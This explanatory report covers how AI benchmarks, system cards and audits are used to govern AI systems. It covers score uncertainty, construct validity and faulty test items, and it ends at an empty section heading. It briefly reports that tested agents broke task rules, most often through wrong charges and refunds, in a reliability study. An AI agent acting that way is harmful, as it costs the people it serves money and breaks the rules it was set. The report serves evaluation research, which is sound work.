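# Benchmarks, audits and reported test scores as tools for governing AI systems at scale

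## Benchmarks, audits and the organisations that rely on them

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI models or systems. Organisations get much of what they know about the AI they buy, build or oversee from benchmark scores, developers' published reports and outside audits. Boards, purchasing departments, regulators and insurers base decisions on this evidence, usually without doing any tests of their own. Benchmarks developed in computer science research and audits in fields such as finance, and both have only recently been used to govern AI.

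### Benchmarks, scores, system cards and audits

*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) divides a benchmark into a test dataset, a task and a metric. The test dataset pairs each input with its desired output and is kept separate from the model's training data. The task is the problem that the dataset represents. The metric is the rule that turns the model's outputs into a numerical score.

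Suppose a city's housing office wants software that sorts tenants' letters into repairs, rent and complaints. Staff collect 500 old letters and label each one by category. The metric is the share of letters on which the model and the staff agree, so a model that agrees on 460 of them scores 92%. If other cities use the same 500 letters to compare products, the office's private test becomes a benchmark in the full sense, since a benchmark is normally a test that a community shares. The score applies to that model under the conditions of that test, such as the instructions it received and the number of attempts it had.

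When a developer releases a model, it reports the model's test results, limits and safeguards in a system card. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, for example, Anthropic judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training to make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to make a new one. It also raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from a misaligned model from "very low" to "low", and reported mixed results against the previous model on its standard safety tests. Some of this is unflattering, which counts in the card's favour, but the judgements are still the developer's own.

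An audit is a systematic examination, against stated criteria, of claims about a system or of an organisation's practices. It produces assurance, which is the justified confidence that other people can place in the auditor's conclusion. In May 2026, for example, the independent evaluator METR reviewed one section of an Anthropic risk report, on the danger of catastrophe from models that automate research and development. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR objected that Anthropic's argument missed the possibility that AI might speed up AI research substantially before it could do all of it. METR wrote two versions of the review, one on the report as it stood and one that took in the changes it expected Anthropic to make. It stated that its conclusions cover Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models, and do not apply to Claude Mythos Preview.

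*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes audits of the companies that build "frontier" AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. Auditors would see non-public information and examine the company as a whole, including its security, its internal use of AI and how it makes safety decisions. The paper proposes four levels of assurance, because audits differ a good deal in how much they can establish.

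### Models and systems, developers and deployers

People easily confuse *model* with *system*, and this causes much of the trouble with test evidence. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) uses "model" for the components that exist independently of any deployment, and "system" for a model within an application. In the housing office, the model is a general language model that a company trained. The system is that model plus its instructions for sorting letters, its link to the office's mailbox, its filters and its permission to open repair tickets. Everything around the model that shapes behaviour is its configuration. When several deployed systems use the same general model, it is called their base model.

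Anthropic offers one model in two configurations, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which have different safeguards. Fable is on general release and refuses certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos has looser limits and is available only to vetted users. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement for the next version.

The September card reports risk tests and standard safety tests on Mythos. This is the cautious choice for judging danger, because Mythos has fewer restrictions. A hospital laboratory needs a different number to know how often Fable will block its legitimate work. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1 blocks fewer harmless requests than Fable 5 did at launch, but that its safeguards are more likely to trigger than those of another model, Opus 5.

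A developer trains a model or substantially extends one. A deployer puts an AI system to use, whether or not it built the system. Many companies do both. Under the definition Brundage and colleagues use, a customer can become a developer by training a model further or adding major new features, such as the ability to operate other software. The housing office is a deployer. It decides which letters the system reads and what happens after a mistake, but it knows little about how the model was developed.

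### Measuring, checking, and who does it

Evaluation means measuring a property, and verification means checking whether a particular claim is true. Brundage and colleagues use "assessment" for any activity that involves either, and their frontier audits involve both. The housing office is doing an evaluation when it runs its 500 letters through a product to see how well the product does. If a vendor advertises 92% and the office tries to confirm the figure, for example by repeating the test or going through the vendor's records of it, that is verification.

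A vendor's true claim about a test will pass verification even if nobody needed the test. Brundage and colleagues note that a verifier has almost nothing to check when a company makes only trivial claims, or none. They therefore want auditors to judge companies against outside standards as well as the companies' own claims.

Assessments also differ in who performs them. *FLARE-AI* (2026) classifies evaluators by their independence: first-party evaluators are in-house, second-party evaluators work under contract, and third-party evaluators are independent. In practice, usage is looser. Brundage and colleagues call for third-party auditors and for payment models that would make auditors less dependent on the companies they examine, which implies that a company can pay an auditor that still counts as a third party. Readers of a "third-party audit" should probably ask who hired the auditor and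 who decided what it could publish.

Self-assessment is still the norm. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) examined 136 provisions on assessing AI and found that 90 provide for self-assessment and 30 allow assessment by an independent third party. Some allow either.

### From a test to a decision

A score passes through several hands before it affects anyone outside the laboratory.

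| Step | What happens | Who relies on the result |
|---|---|---|
| Test | An evaluator runs a model or system on a set of tasks | Engineers, who use it to guide development |
| Score | The metric turns the outputs into a number | Researchers and purchasers comparing products |
| Report | The developer chooses results and publishes them, often in a system card | Purchasers, regulators, the press |
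| Audit | An examiner checks claims or practices against criteria | Boards, insurers, regulators |
| Decision | Someone approves, buys, insures or rejects a system | The deployer's staff and customers |
| Portfolio | The deployer runs the system alongside all its others | Everyone whom those systems affect |

In practice the order varies, and many systems are deployed without any audit. But each step depends on the earlier ones, so an early mistake can go uncorrected through all the later ones. An auditor may confirm that a report is accurate, and a board may read the audit carefully, even though the original test had little to do with the job the system now does.

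Boards, purchasers, regulators and insurers need different things from benchmarks and audits. A board needs to know whether the company's own controls work, and Brundage and colleagues propose giving boards the full audit report and the public a summary or redacted version. Purchasers want to choose between products without becoming experts in testing them. Regulators want to know whether a company has met its obligations. According to Eriksson and colleagues, the EU's AI Act relies on benchmarks to judge the accuracy of high-risk systems and to decide which general-purpose models pose systemic risk. Insurers need figures to set prices, and some exclude harms from AI altogether because they lack those figures.

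The people affected by an AI system's decisions have the least information about it. A tenant whose letter about a broken boiler is misfiled by a city's AI system has not read the system card and has no say in which product the city buys. The tenant depends on everyone who read the system's documentation earlier having asked the right questions.

### Why these instruments became central

The word "benchmark" comes from land surveying, where it meant a groove in a surface that served as a fixed point for measuring heights. AI testing dates back to the Turing test in the 1950s. Benchmarks later became a research tool, with public leaderboards that ranked models by score. Safety benchmarks multiplied late, and in one survey that Eriksson and colleagues cite, about 46% of them dated from 2023. Developers began publishing test results at release in "model cards", and later in system cards. *Who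 Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) cites work on bias audits from 2020 and a growing body of work from 2022 onwards in which researchers argue that such evidence is credible only if outsiders can examine models independently of their developers. In July 2026 Illinois passed a law that requires large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026). In late September six companies signed a White House commitment to independent audits and stronger internal controls, as Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. In early December they agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for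 external auditor*.

Low cost is a good part of why organisations rely on benchmarks. Once a benchmark exists, a developer can run it repeatedly while a model is still in training. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a draft from the US standards institute, says that such tests cannot meet every aim but recommends them particularly to organisations short of time, expertise or resources. Some benchmarks are expensive to run, however. Eriksson and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to get a high score on ARC-AGI, a benchmark of abstract puzzles.

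Repetition and comparison matter at least as much. *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) attributes the popularity of benchmarks to metrics that are standardised, scalable and reproducible across models, teams and time. According to *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor* (Abdu and Jacobs, 2026), evaluators can compare many systems directly on some dimension because they apply one generic method to all of them instead of examining each on its own terms. This comparison loses context. GPT-4's pass on the bar exam made headlines, but Abdu and Jacobs point out that passing the exam is different from practising law. The problem of construct validity is how far a score is evidence of the quality it is said to measure.

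An organisation can instead design tests around its own work. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), also a draft, sets out a four-stage method for this. Such tests should fit the organisation better, but they take more effort and allow little comparison with other organisations' results. A housing office approached by six vendors is likely to get more from an imperfect common test than from six demonstrations that the vendors designed themselves.

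Secrecy is another problem. Brundage and colleagues note that outsiders can seldom learn the exact conditions of a developer's test, or whether the company softened or withheld bad results. Deployers are outsiders too. Kalkar and colleagues observe that deployers need tests in their own setting but rarely have the information from the developer that such tests require. Some contracts also forbid testing. Ho and colleagues describe a prominent law school that nearly signed a licence for an AI product that barred the school from any "test or review" of the system. Last-minute negotiation removed the clause. When a customer cannot inspect a product and may not be free to test it, a published score or an auditor's opinion can be the best evidence available.

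Brundage and colleagues report that outside testing by government institutes in Britain and the United States found safety problems in models before release, which the developers then dealt with. They also expect audits to help the market, because without them a careless company can make the same safety claims as a careful one at lower cost, and purchasers have no good way to tell the two apart.

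In other industries, Abdu and Jacobs argue, experts and interested parties first agree on a standard, and evaluators then test products against it. In AI, the tests have come first and have taken the place of the standard, and the companies that sell AI design many of them. New benchmarks appear constantly, with little agreement on which suits which purpose, so a company can pick the ones that make its products look good. This is a serious objection to letting developers choose the tests, but a weaker one to common testing itself, since a purchaser or regulator who chose the benchmark would avoid most of the problem.

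### One tested system and everything else

So far the housing office has had one system to manage, but large organisations have portfolios, meaning all the AI systems they run or are responsible for. Ho and colleagues report that US federal agencies declared 1,700 uses of AI in 2024, more than double the 2023 number, and labelled over a tenth of them as affecting people's rights or safety. Audits take money and skilled labour, so nobody will examine every such system in depth. For most of them, managers will have to reason from evidence about the base model, an earlier version, or a similar system in another department.

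Researchers disagree about how far such reasoning can go. Brundage and colleagues focus on the developer, because an improvement to a frontier model benefits many applications that depend on it. They add that an audit of a company further down the supply chain is fully credible only if someone has audited the underlying model too. Kalkar and colleagues argue that a finding should apply only to the version, setting and use that the evaluator examined, and should not automatically extend to a different workflow or group of users. For example, one model may both draft emails and screen job applicants, and perhaps only the screening needs an independent evaluation. The two positions are partly compatible, since Brundage and colleagues also want separate assessments of high-risk deployments. They leave open how much a deployer may infer from a test of the shared model.

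Suppose the city runs 200 other systems that nobody has tested, many of them on the same base model as the letter sorter. The shared model is a reason to expect some of the letter sorter's good results to carry over, but also to expect the same mistake in several departments on the same day. The vendor may also replace the model next month, and the 92% would then describe a product that the city no longer uses.

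## How a benchmark score is computed and how uncertain it is

The letter sorter's 92% score would have been different if the housing office had picked other letters, worded the instructions differently or marked the answers another way.

### From test items to a score

An evaluator first chooses the test items. If the housing office took all 500 letters from one cold January, most would simply report broken boilers, and almost any product would do well. The choice can also change which product scores highest. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) lists the sample of tasks and the mix of easy and hard ones among the factors that alter the ranking of AI agents. These are systems that take actions, such as searching the web or changing a record, as well as writing answers.

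The next choice is the prompt, the instructions that go to the model with each item. If the office's prompt does not explain where to file a complaint about a late repair, the model has to guess, and some of its errors will be due to gaps in the instructions. In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of government bodies from nine countries and the EU, published guidance on such choices for outside evaluators. *Best Practice* advises them to mark every model by the same rules, but to let prompts differ when the aim is to find out what each model can do at its best. An office that would tune the prompt for whichever product it bought should probably test each product with a tuned prompt.

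A model's score also depends on how it is run. Many models have a setting for how much they reason before answering, and more reasoning generally raises both the score and the cost. The company that hosts a model may run a compressed copy or limit how much text it can take in, so the same model can have quite different abilities on different hosts. An agent's score also depends on its scaffold, the software that connects the model to its tools.

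Ghaderi (2026), in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, started from the problem that two papers can report different scores for a model of the same name on the same benchmark, and readers cannot tell why. Ghaderi rated twelve well-known papers from 0 to 1 on how fully they disclosed their test set-up. The eight papers on agent benchmarks averaged 0.38, and the four on older, static benchmarks averaged 0.66. None of the eight agent papers disclosed the cost of running the models. One person did all the rating in a single pass, so the averages are rough.

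The model then answers each item, once or several times. Its answers usually involve some randomness, which a setting called temperature controls. Some variation remains even at temperature zero, partly because the host's computers process requests in changing batches. *MARO* (2026), a paper on answering questions about Korean policy reports, cites evidence that this variation can change which model ranks higher.

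Grading the letter sorter is simple because staff have already labelled the letters, so a program can check for an exact match. Evaluators grade computer code with a test suite, which runs the model's program and checks the results. Free text, such as a reply to a tenant, needs a human judge or another model. Model judges are cheap, but *MARO* lists several known biases: they favour longer answers, their own answers, and answers in a particular position on the page. They may also grade the same answer differently the next time.

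*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) includes a judge's false positive and false negative rates in the estimate of a model's score. If 85% of a model's replies are acceptable, and the judge passes 95% of the acceptable replies and 10% of the bad ones, the unadjusted score is 0.85 × 0.95 + 0.15 × 0.10, or about 82%. Grading more replies will not correct this error.

Finally, the evaluator combines the marks into a score. If a model has a 60% chance of getting any item right on each attempt and makes three attempts per item, its average score is 60%. The score is 65% if the evaluator counts an item as solved when at least two attempts succeed, and 94% if one success is enough.

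### The standard error of a score

Even with all these choices fixed, another 500 letters would have given the office a slightly different score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the items in a benchmark as a random draw from a much larger pool of possible items. When the items are independent and each answer is simply right or wrong, the standard error of the score is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

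where p is the score as a fraction and n is the number of items. This is roughly how far the score tends to land from the score on the whole pool. For 92% on 500 letters it comes to 1.2 points. A range of 1.96 standard errors either side will contain the pool's score about 95% of the time, so the office can report 92%, give or take 2.4 points. Halving that margin takes four times as many letters. HumanEval, a well-known coding benchmark, has only 164 problems, and a score of 85% on it carries a margin of about 5.5 points.

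Miller noted in 2024 that question-and-answer benchmark scores seldom came with error bars, and *Measuring what Matters* (2025) still had to recommend statistical methods for comparing models.

The formula gives too small a margin when items come in related groups, or clusters. Suppose the office's 500 letters came from 100 tenants who wrote five each, and the model always got either all or none of a tenant's letters right. The office would then have only 100 independent observations, and its margin would be 5.3 points instead of 2.4. Real benchmarks usually fall between this case and full independence. Miller computed clustered standard errors, which account for the correlation between results in the same group, for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. On DROP, which asks many questions about each passage of text, the clustered standard error was three times the simple one. It was nearly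 twice the simple one on MGSM, which repeats the same maths questions in several languages, and only a tenth larger on the reading test RACE-H.

Miller divides a score's uncertainty into a part that comes from which items happen to be in the test and a part that comes from the model's inconsistency on a given item. Running the model several times on each item reduces only the second part, while adding new items reduces both. In an example where item difficulty is spread evenly, two answers per item cut the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third compared with one answer, and four cut it by half, but no number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds.

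Some evaluators set the temperature to zero to get a steadier score. Miller advises against this unless they want to study the model at that temperature. In one of the paper's true-or-false examples, setting it to zero raises the expected score from 67% to 75%, although the model is the same.

The standard error also leaves out grading errors. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) looks at how much results depend on the choice of judge model and the wording of its prompt. In two applications, on safety and on political ideology, simple standard errors were 53–70% smaller than those that allowed for these choices, so the true uncertainty was two to three times the simple estimate. The problem gets worse as the test grows, because the simple standard error keeps shrinking while the judge's errors remain.

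### Comparing two models on the same items

Suppose model A scores 85% on the office's test and model B scores 82%. If each had sorted a separate sample of 500 letters, the standard error of the gap would be the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors, about 2.3 points. The gap would be 3 points, give or take about 4.6, so B might well be the better model.

But both models sorted the same letters, and the office can compare them letter by letter.

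| | Model B right | Model B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Model A right** | 397 letters | 28 letters |
| **Model A wrong** | 13 letters | 62 letters |

The models were both right or both wrong on 459 letters, so the gap comes entirely from the other 41. Model A alone was right on about 5.5% of all the letters (a) and model B alone on about 2.5% (b). The standard error of the gap is √((a + b − (a − b)²)/n), or a little under 1.3 points. The gap is now 3 points, give or take about 2.5. Model A is probably better at sorting letters like these, but its real lead could be as small as half a point, and the office might reasonably choose B if it costs less.

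Comparing two models item by item narrows the margin of error without extra testing, because models tend to find the same items hard. This requires each model's result on every item. A purchaser who has only two developers' overall scores must use the wider margin, and even that is too narrow if the developers used different prompts or settings. The reported gap may not reflect a real difference between the models. *evalci* (2026), a paper on software for these calculations, points out that when one model is tested twice, its two scores can differ by more than the reported gap between two models.

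Leaderboards add another difficulty because they compare many pairs of models. Six models make 15 pairs, and if an evaluator accepts a 5% risk of finding a false difference in each pair, the chance of finding at least one is about 54% when the comparisons are independent. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) extended Miller's methods to any number of models and applied them to six models on 1,497 shared questions. Claims about which model beats which held up only when the analysis accounted for both the shared questions and the number of comparisons.

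### The fixed test and the wider set of items

The office's 92% could describe how well the product sorts these 500 letters or how well it would sort future letters of the same kind. The NIST report *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (AI 800-3; Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) calls the first benchmark accuracy and the second generalised accuracy.

The best estimate may be 92% for both benchmark accuracy and generalised accuracy, but the margins of error differ. Benchmark accuracy covers a fixed set of letters, so the only uncertainty is whether the model would answer them differently next time. The estimate of generalised accuracy also depends on which letters the office happened to pick. According to *New Report*, NIST's summary of the work, the usual simple calculation gives too wide a margin for benchmark accuracy but a valid one for generalised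 accuracy. The evidence can therefore show a clear difference between two models on the fixed test but be too weak to show which would do better on the wider set, the result purchasers nearly always want.

The NIST team recommends generalised linear mixed models, which other fields have long used. Roughly, the method estimates an ability for each AI model and a difficulty for each question, then converts the difference into the probability of a correct answer. It treats the questions as a sample from a larger population. Keller and colleagues tried it on 22 AI models and three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite. Its estimates of generalised accuracy were similar to those from plain averaging but had narrower margins of error. The added precision depends on extra assumptions about the data, which evaluators can partly check.

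The method also revealed differences that an average would hide. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of science questions, chemistry was especially hard for the 22 models, and the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of models averaged roughly 83% on each of two tasks, one about reading small tables and one about spotting invalid arguments. Results varied more between questions on the table task, and more between repeated runs of the same question on the argument task. Identifying the hard questions would therefore help more with fixing the table task than the argument task.

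### Average success and consistency

Suppose a system has a 90% chance of handling a certain repair request correctly, and eight tenants in one block send that request. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all eight succeed is 0.9^8, or about 43%. Evaluators call the rate at which all k attempts succeed pass^k, which is the relevant measure here because every tenant needs a correct result. They call the rate at which at least one of k attempts succeeds pass@k, which suits a programmer who can try several answers and keep the one that works.

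A 90% average can also come from a system that always succeeds on nine kinds of request and always fails on the tenth. Staff could handle the tenth kind themselves. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) designed twelve measures to show such differences. To measure outcome consistency, they run each task several times, take its success rate p, compute (2p − 1)² and average over the tasks. A task that always succeeds scores 1, and so does a task that always fails, because people can plan around steady failure. A task that succeeds in three runs out of five scores 0.04.

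The Princeton team tested 15 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used GAIA, a set of 165 research tasks that involve web browsing and files, and τ-bench, a simulation of airline customer service. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, so the team kept only the other 26.

| Quality | How the team measured it | Main results |
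|---|---|---|
| Consistency of outcomes, actions and costs | Ran each task five times | Low consistency of outcomes in all models; similar actions, but in varying order; smaller models often at least as consistent as larger ones |
| Robustness to faults, format changes and rewording | Caused faults in about a fifth of tool calls, changed data formats, reworded each task five ways | Most models coped with faults and new formats; rewording caused large drops for several models on GAIA |
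| Predictability of success | Asked each agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 after a task | Recent models judged their overall success rate better, but on GAIA were no better at picking out their own failures |
| Safety, meaning how often agents broke rules and how serious it was | Had a model judge check records of each run | Recent models broke fewer rules; wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation |

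Accuracy rose steadily over the two years of releases. Overall reliability, an average of consistency, robustness and predictability, improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. The team left safety out of this average because good behaviour in ordinary cases could otherwise hide a rare disaster.

Rabanser and colleagues argue that high accuracy does not ensure reliability, because accuracy guarantees consistency only when a model is always right, and two models with equal accuracy can fail in very different ways. Their argument is convincing for the models they tested, but it will matter less for any task on which newer models get close to 100%.

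Their data supports the general trend better than it supports any ranking of two models. With 26 tasks, a score of 80% from a single run has a margin of error of about 15 points, and repeating the run five times removes only part of that. The team also used one scaffold per benchmark and ran models at temperature zero where it could, which may make them look more reliable than they would be in use. The published version corrects a mistake in how the preprint calculated outcome consistency, so the preprint's figures for that measure are unreliable.

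### What evaluators should record

Readers can check little of this unless the evaluator keeps and shares good records. NIST's draft on automated benchmarks, AI 800-2, sets out practices for this, and Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) reviews them one by one. Under the draft, evaluators should document their test settings, including the number of trials per item, and account for variation in both the model's answers and the choice of items. They should also qualify their claims and consider publishing results item by item to make paired comparisons possible. The draft lists releasing full transcripts as an emerging practice.

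The Princeton researchers object that the draft treats repeated trials mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. They want repeated trials to be a basic requirement, and they want testing to aim at measuring reliability as well as capability. Their position seems right for agents that act without supervision, but for a cheap screening test, the money for repeated trials would often be better spent on more test items.

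AI 800-2 still appears to be a draft. NIST released it on January 30, 2026 and took comments until March 31, and the international network's July guidance still linked to the draft version. The institute has since moved on to related subjects. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), from November 24, invites comments until late February on a separate draft about how to measure the extra help that people get from AI. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the US government's current term for AI.)

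The network's guidance builds on AI 800-2 and is more specific about records. It asks evaluators to keep:

- the model version, the company that hosted it, and the exact version of the test code
- the prompts, temperature, reasoning effort and other settings, including those they tried and dropped
- whether safeguards were on, and any attempts to get round them
- the number of trials per item, the scoring rules, and how they combined the marks
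- full logs of the model's inputs and outputs, and of any model judge's work

Evaluators should also report a margin of error and, if a model grades the answers, check its grades against human judgements on a representative sample. The guidance suggests comparing early results with the developer's published scores, because a large gap may mean the host is running a degraded copy of the model. It mainly covers tests simpler than those for agents, and refers readers to other work on agents, including the Princeton study.

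The network warns evaluators not to tune prompts on the items that produce the final score, and suggests keeping 20–30% of the items for the final test as a starting point. A smaller final test makes the score less certain. If the housing office kept 125 of its 500 letters for the final test, the margin on a score of 92% would grow from 2.4 points to 4.8. The office could collect more letters or tune on a smaller share, since the number of items matters more than the percentage, according to the guidance. The network does not say which practices an evaluator with little money should put first.

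## Whether a score measures what its reader needs to know

Suppose the housing office wants urgent repairs to reach the right team on the same day. The 92% score measures how often the product agrees with the labels staff put on old letters. Even if the office makes no mistakes in running the test, the score is only indirect evidence about urgent repairs, and it is weaker still if staff labelled the letters in a hurry.

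### From a phenomenon to a claim

*Measuring what Matters*, a review of language model benchmarks, breaks the reasoning behind a score into four parts. The phenomenon is the quality someone wants to know about, the task stands in for the phenomenon, the metric scores the task, and the claim is what people conclude about the phenomenon. In the benchmark GSM8K, for example, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer school word problems, and the metric counts the answers that exactly match the key. A developer might claim, based on a high score, that its model reasons well about mathematics. Construct validity is the degree to which the score supports that claim.

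The reasoning can go wrong at any point. The office may never have settled what counts as a complaint. Its 500 letters may all be in English when many tenants write in other languages. Its metric penalizes filing a gas leak under "rent" no more than filing a dripping tap there. Even if the product sorts letters well, a claim that it will save staff time needs other evidence. The same score can be good evidence for one claim and poor evidence for another, so calling a benchmark valid makes little sense unless the claim is specified.

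Psychologists developed the idea for tests of things nobody can observe directly, such as personality, and they look for several kinds of evidence. Content validity means that the items cover every important part of the phenomenon. *Measuring what Matters* gives the example of AIME, an American maths competition that forbids calculators. Its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a benchmark that reuses those questions cannot show how a model handles awkward numbers. Ecological validity is how closely the test resembles the real setting. One benchmark in the review is only partly realistic because it gives models shopping requests from real people but has the models shop on a mock website.

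Predictive validity is how well scores predict later performance. Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, point to the SAT, an exam many American students take before university. The College Board, which runs it, publishes long-term studies of how well scores predict university grades. The housing office could do the same on a small scale by checking whether products with higher scores later cause fewer misfiled repairs.

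Convergent validity means that different tests of the same quality agree. For example, two tests of whether models refuse dangerous requests should rank a group of models in roughly the same order. Discriminant validity means that tests of different qualities agree less. If a test of social bias ranks models in the same order as reasoning tests do, it is probably measuring reasoning.

### How benchmark papers handle validity

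*Measuring what Matters* examines how carefully benchmark developers deal with these questions. It began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, none later than 2024. A keyword search left 2,189 papers, and screening by a language model left 522. Twenty-nine experts read those and kept 445, each of which introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark. The experts answered 21 questions about every paper.

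| Part of the reasoning | What the experts found |
|---|---|
| Phenomenon | 78.2% of papers defined it; 47.8% of those definitions were contested |
| Task | Fewer than 10% of benchmarks used complete real-world tasks; 28.5% used only artificial ones |
| Metric | 81.3% relied at least partly on exact matches; 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results |
| Claim | 53.4% of papers offered evidence of construct validity |

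Contested definitions are a particular problem in alignment work, where benchmarks are meant to measure qualities such as "harmlessness". Two developers can both report a harmlessness score and have tested quite different things. Only 16% of these papers checked whether the gaps between the models they ranked could be chance.

Some benchmarks also test skills they weren't designed to test. About a fifth of the benchmarks in the review required answers in a set format, such as a structured data file, so a model could lose marks for giving the right answer in the wrong format. The review recommends testing formatting separately. The housing office, though, can't use a product that writes tickets in the wrong format, however well it interprets letters, so it may want to test both skills together.

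The percentages are approximate. When two experts read the same 46 papers, their answers agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). The 53.4% includes papers that offered any evidence of validity, however weak. Benchmarks have also changed since 2024, with many more tests of agents.

### Whether tests of the same quality agree

Even if a review of papers shows that authors left out evidence, the benchmark might be sound. Desai, Truong and colleagues examined the scores themselves in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (September 2026). They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 17 for capabilities such as reasoning and knowledge and 39 for safety qualities such as bias and refusal. They grouped the benchmarks by the quality each was supposed to measure, ranked the models on every benchmark, and calculated how closely each pair of rankings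 matched.

Scores on safety benchmarks with the same label often agreed only weakly, so a model near the top on one test may do badly on another. This does not prove that any of the tests is bad. Desai and colleagues point out that the benchmarks may define the same safety quality in different but reasonable ways, and few if any AI benchmarks have been validated enough to serve as a reference point. But a purchaser who sees one safety score should not assume that another test with the same label would have given a similar result.

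Among capability benchmarks, a reasoning test and a knowledge test often ranked models as similarly as two reasoning tests did. Perhaps the tests fail to separate the two abilities, or perhaps stronger models tend to be better at both. Either way, a purchaser learns less from ten capability scores than the ten labels suggest. In some cases, benchmarks with the same format, such as multiple choice, agreed more closely than benchmarks on the same subject.

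The clearest mismatch was in BBQ, a set of questions about people from different social groups. One way to score it is by accuracy, and model rankings on that score were closer to those on reasoning tests than to those on other bias tests, possibly because picking the right answer takes careful reading. BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result in recent commercial model releases. A company that wants to use such a model to screen job applicants could easily mistake what is mostly a reasoning score for evidence of fairness.

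Desai and colleagues also cite earlier work finding that many safety benchmarks rank models in roughly the same order as general capability does. A developer's safety score on such a benchmark can rise just because the new model is more capable. The September study covered only automatically scored tests with a single exchange, so its findings may not hold for tests of agents.

### Defects in the test items

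Even a well-chosen task is no use if its items are broken, as many were in τ-bench. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) reports a search for such errors in 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks.

One AI agent collected each task's instructions, the software the model would use, and the tests or answer key. A second agent, running on Claude Opus 4.7, inspected these files for faults. It had to cite the file behind each finding, suggest a fix, and grade the fault as minor or major. A major fault makes the task unsolvable. In one example, the instructions require the model to search a project's history with a program that isn't installed. In another, a test rejects a correct program because its output lacks a blank line at the end.

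The agent found major faults in 25.7% of tasks and only minor ones in another 15.1%. Mathematics had the lowest share of tasks with major faults, at 13.2%, followed by coding at 14.1%. The highest shares were in some of the areas where a wrong score would do the most harm: safety and alignment (42.2%), medicine (41.5%) and professional work (38.4%). About half the faults in safety benchmarks were in the grading, often because the tasks need a model judge or a complicated marking scheme.

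Removing the faulty tasks raised average scores by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and by 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2, which tests work at a computer's command line. Some rise was to be expected, since an unsolvable task lowers every model's score. Model rankings also changed, which matters more to buyers.

The auditing agent makes mistakes. Human experts checked 56 of its major findings, fully agreeing with 73% and at least partly agreeing with 91%. If the stricter figure held everywhere, roughly 19% of tasks would have major faults instead of 25.7%. The agent also misses faults. An audit with a slightly older model clearly identified 14 of the 21 problems that the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2 had separately fixed. The 56 findings came from 12 prominent benchmarks, so the agent could be more or less accurate on safety tests in general. The true figure for safety is uncertain,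 but the agent would have to be very inaccurate for the reported 42.2% not to be a concern.

Another kind of audit changes the test items slightly and checks whether the score responds as it should. Rewording a question should not affect the score, but changing its substance often should. *Auditing the Audit* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, July 2026) tried this on five safety benchmarks and two small open models. It also recorded errors in the audit itself, including a bug that appeared while the team was repairing an earlier one. In one case, their program relabelled the answer options, but the scoring program built its own copy of each question and ignored the new labels. The scores therefore stayed the same, which would have looked like evidence that the benchmark was robust. In another, the scoring program could read only 44% of one model's answers and marked the rest wrong.

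Li and colleagues sorted the problems into five types:

- edits that never reach the scoring program
- software that misreads answers
- scoring that departs from the benchmark's own rules
- margins of error that ignore the pairing between original and edited items
- a measure that does not suit the benchmark, such as one that penalises a fair model for treating two social groups alike

Someone who read only the final figures would see none of these. The team also drew up six checks for such audits. None of its ten combinations of model and benchmark could pass all six, because two of the checks were still only proposals.

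Li and colleagues' case study is small, and they do not extend its findings to other kinds of audit. Wang and colleagues' agent reads tasks for faults instead of editing them, so most of the five problems would not affect it directly. But a reader still cannot judge either kind of audit from its headline number. Wang and colleagues released every finding with its evidence, so anyone who doubts the 42.2% can look at individual safety tasks.

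### The SWE-bench case

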